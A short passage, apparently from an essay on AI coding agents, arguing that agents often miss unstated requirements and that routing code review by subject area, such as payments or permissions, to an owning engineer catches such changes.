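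The most important exception in the argument is for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This covers even everyday requests such as "take 20 off". The agents would have to notice that something was missing before they could send such a change to a person, and the models in Trinh and colleagues' software tasks asked about only a minority of the gaps.

A rule that assigns reviewers by the subject of a change does not depend on the agent detecting a problem. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. Under a similar rule, `sale_price` could go to someone who knows how the shop sets its prices, even if no agent flagged the request as unclear.
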